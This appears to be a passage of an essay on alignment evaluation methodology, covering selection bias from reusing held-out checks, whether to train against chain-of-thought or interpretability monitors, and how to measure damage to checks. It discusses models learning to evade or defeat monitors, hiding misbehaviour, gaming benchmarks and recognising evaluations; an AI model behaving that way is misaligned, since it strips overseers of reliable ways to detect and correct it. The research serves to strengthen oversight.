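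Developers can also lower the limit on the bias, from 0.061 to 0.043, by picking at random from the ten best of 100 variants, but they give up some quality. A fixed pass mark, as in MacDermott's search, stops the bias from growing with the number of attempts.

### When each attempt builds on the last

The table covers the case where the developers fix their list of variants in advance. In practice they use each result to decide what to try next, which can make the bias much larger. A hundred yes-or-no answers can lead the developers to any of 2¹⁰⁰ variants. The information can therefore reach 100 × log 2, or 69 units, and the upper limit on the bias rises from 0.06 to 0.24.

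Reusing a held-out test can raise scores on it without any real improvement. Suppose a test has 625 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are coin flips, so that no agent can truly do better than 50%. A developer could submit 100 sets of random guesses and learn only whether each scored above half. If the developer then reverses the guesses in the sets that didn't and answers every question by majority vote, the result will score about 62% on this test and 50% on any new one. The best single set of guesses would have scored only about 55%. No sensible developer does this on purpose, but thirty rounds of small adjustments, each kept if the score went up, work in a similar way.

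Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst can query the held-out data only through an algorithm, which compares the answer to each question on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. The analyst can ask a great many questions as long as few of them overfit the training data.

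The best-known test of how much reuse matters in practice gave a more reassuring result than the theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but their ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. If years of reuse had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder.

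The size of the test probably explains some of this. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the score of a model that gets 75% of them right has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The best-scoring of 1,000 equally good models would look only 0.6 points better than it is. An alignment audit with 100 scenarios can have a standard error of 5 points, in which case the best-scoring of 1,000 would look 16 points better than it is.

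Automated researchers can reuse a held-out check many times for little money. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the August 2026 project in which Claude devised fixes for ten alignment failures. Five AI researchers worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each. They never saw the test questions, but they saw a score for every attempt and a leaderboard of all the other attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that the winning score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150. If all 150 methods had been equally good, with independent normal errors, the winner's score would have been about 2.6 standard errors above its true performance.

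They dealt with this by keeping three kinds of test separate:

- The AI researchers improved their methods against three to five benchmarks for each failure.
- A further benchmark, hidden from the AI researchers, showed whether the top-ranked method for each failure generalised. It also determined which of the leading methods went on to the final audit.
- Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations with a model, supplied the final audit, and nobody selected anything on its results.

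The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every Petri comparison. In a separate experiment on two larger models, however, the AI researchers spent a week improving the Petri scores directly, so Petri served as the target there instead of a final test.

### Errors that a fresh sample repeats

Russo and Zou define noise as whatever changes when someone collects the data again. Their bound therefore covers chance errors but not flaws the check always has. A probe that overrates confident wording will do so on every new set of solutions, so under their bound, that preference is part of the probe's true score.

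Suppose 100 variants of the agent vary independently in quality and confidence, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The audit score is the sum of the two, measured on so many test cases that sampling error is negligible. The variant with the best audit score will score about 0.11 above average, but only half of that comes from quality. Repeating the audit on fresh test cases would give the same 0.11. H is then a second selection score, and selecting on it has all the same effects as selecting on the oversight signal (S).

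Retesting the winner on new cases corrects for luck, but finding a flaw in the original check takes a different kind of check. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalise. In their main experiment, they combined benchmarks with different sources and framings and scored methods by a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark at its starting level. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), the benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three different ways, but a flaw shared by all the benchmarks would still go undetected.

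### Which signals to train on

Developers have a limited number of checks and have to decide which to use in training. The strictest policy is never to train on signals from a model's internals or its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes two versions of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He would train only on a model's final output and reserve every method of analysing how the model produced it for detecting misbehaviour.

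The strongest argument for this position is that wrongly training on a signal is a worse mistake than needlessly holding it back. A developer who holds back a signal needlessly gets a somewhat worse model, but has the checks needed to see that it is worse. If the developer trains on a signal that should have been held back, the model may look fine until it does harm.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth extends the argument to outputs. Rewarding answers that look good to a judge also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so he opposes training on human ratings too. He would prefer to write the intended goal directly into a model's internals once researchers understand them well enough. His position is consistent, but nobody can yet write goals into a model this way. Given his argument, defenders of the strict rule need a further reason to allow training on outputs.

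Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all alignment training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. He considers it an empirical question whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs. For some properties, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching, he thinks internals might even be the best place to look. Nanda also doubts that developers would give up much by training on internals, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts for audits.

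He expects that the probe has to be very robust if a model can do well on its task only by defeating it. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. He would worry less about training a model to write tidier code than about training meant to make it honest.

Nanda would worry most about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so and continuing to train against it. After training against one frozen probe, it is probably still possible to fit a new one. Repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to have no readable representation at all. A reader objected that if a model's representation has moved once in a way a new probe could follow, it will probably move that way again. Nanda replied that repeated refitting applies far more pressure, but neither had an experiment to cite.

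Another argument in the discussion under the essay is that many reward models are simple classifiers on a network's last layer, much like probes, and training on them doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. But a reward model's classifier usually reads a separate network, so this precedent better supports training against a frozen detector like Cundy and Gleave's than against a probe on the model being trained.

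Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggests that training on a model's internals would be safe if the reward could change the model's desires but not its beliefs. In his account, the human brain gets reward partly from interpreting its own beliefs, but this reward changes only its desires. Prediction errors change its beliefs, so the beliefs don't drift towards whatever earns reward. A language model holds beliefs and desires in the same weights, and separating them looks very hard. One suggestion is gradient routing, which limits the weights that a given training signal can alter.

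Bronson Schoen's reply to Nanda gives the missing reason for treating outputs differently. Schoen wants to keep a detector held out, and causal order determines which detectors are left. A model's internal activations produce its reasoning, which helps to produce its output. Developers who train on outputs can therefore still inspect the reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still inspect the internals. If they train on the internals and can no longer detect the bad behaviour there, they have nothing further upstream to inspect. However, the experiments on output penalties showed that training on outputs can change the reasoning too, so the upstream check is safer but not fully reliable.

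Schoen also objects to leaving the question to future evidence, because he expects companies to adopt any technique that helps their products unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. In the comments on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a reader who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reported that their reasoning lacked the worst of the garbling found in the released model. The reader complained that an obvious loss of legibility hadn't stopped the company from using the technique, though the report doesn't prove that safety training caused the garbling.

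Nanda answered that "held-out detector" covers many tools. If linear probes fail, non-linear ones may still work, and a probe for one concept may keep working after a probe for another fails. He also wants critics to show that a damaged tool was useful before the damage. Written reasoning is clearly useful, but he thinks interpretability has so far proved useful only in probes that detect misuse.

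I find Schoen's argument and Nanda's compatible on the main point.

 Both turn on which tools survive which kind of training, and they differ mainly over what companies should do before anyone knows.

### Training, tuning and a final alarm

Another position is that developers should use different checks for different purposes, much as Chen and colleagues did. Developers should train on few checks or none, use others to compare training methods, and reserve the best for a final test. If a model fails that test, they should abandon the model or the whole approach instead of making adjustments until a model passes.

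Russo and Zou's bound lets us compare these jobs on one scale, at least for chance errors. A single yes-or-no answer carries at most log 2, or 0.69, units of information. With a standard error of 0.02, it can inflate the score of whatever the developers keep by at most 0.024. Thirty such answers, each guiding the next attempt, raise the limit to 0.13, and a training run may use its signal millions of times.

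An alarm keeps this advantage only if developers rarely act on its details. If they read the failing transcripts and fix the cause, they learn far more from the check than whether the model passed. Their fix may be more general than a penalty would have been, but passing the check afterward is weaker evidence than passing it the first time would have been.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who suggests borrowing a correction from statistics. Developers would apply stricter scrutiny to models that have gone through more rounds of adjustment. They would also keep a few tools out of training altogether and stop the process if any of them found a problem. For example, suppose developers want at most a 5% chance of mistaking luck for an improvement, and the standard error is 0.02. With one variant, they should require a gain of 0.033. With 100 variants, the Bonferroni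 correction divides the 5% by 100, which raises the required gain to 0.066. Such corrections don't help with a flaw that the check always has.

Holding back the best check means giving up the best training signal. In Aether's experiments, a strong monitor in the reward was hard to evade and seemed to do the other checks little harm, while a weak one damaged the probes. A developer who trains on the weak monitor and saves the strong one for the end may therefore cause the problem that the strong one is meant to detect. A careful human audit is too slow to score millions of outputs, so holding it back sacrifices little. For two automated monitors of unequal strength, the choice depends on how much training on each would damage the other.

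*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that with enough diverse checks, it might be reasonable to train on all of them, and compares this to parents, who seldom leave a lesson untaught just to test their child later. Critics in the comments reply that without a held-out check, developers can't find out whether the diversity worked. The critics seem right, because parents also see their children in situations nobody planned as lessons, while a developer about to release a model may have no equivalent.

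### Measuring the damage before relying on a check

Developers could settle much of this by experiment. They would need models with a known fault, such as a planted tendency to hard-code answers, and a way to label each case that doesn't use any of the checks under study. They would then proceed as follows:

1. Score a sample of labelled cases with every check.
2. Train one copy of the model against the first check, another against the second, and so on, with several random seeds for each.
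3. Train control copies on the same base objective (B) with no oversight signal.
4. Label new outputs from every copy, and record how often the fault still occurs.
5. Measure how well each check separates the remaining bad cases from the good ones, and compare the result with the control.

With six checks and five seeds, this takes 35 runs and gives an estimate for each of the 30 pairs of trained and held-out checks. Chen and colleagues trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour each on one GPU. At that rate the grid would take less than a day of GPU time, though reinforcement learning against a monitor would probably take longer. Adding rows for a refitted probe and for a probe whose score enters only the reward could also answer Nanda's questions.

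The main practical difficulty is finding enough bad cases when faults are rare. With 100 good and 100 bad cases, a d-prime of 2 has a standard error of about 0.17, which is too large to detect moderate damage. With 400 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.09, but if training has cut the fault to 2% of outputs, finding 400 bad cases means labelling about 20,000 outputs. More outputs also can't replace more training runs, because runs that differ only in their seed can have very different results.

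The scores used to choose a check are also noisy. Suppose five candidates for H suffer equal damage and each comparison with the control has a standard error of 0.12. The candidate that looks best will, on average, look about 0.14 better than it is, so developers should repeat the measurement for the check they pick. Planted faults show only how the checks handle those faults, and a model that hides something nobody thought to plant may behave differently.

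### Confidence in the checks companies use now

The evidence companies publish falls well short of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A control run and a table of the damage to each check would help outsiders judge.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. One of the four supporting claims rests on the company's alignment assessment. The others rest on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, and the particular training processes used. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

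METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions.

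Their doubt about detection concerns the likelihood ratio. If the assessment would have looked much the same for a more dangerous model, a reassuring result should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. That estimate then depends on prior beliefs and on what the models can do, and the limits of their abilities will offer less reassurance as the models improve.
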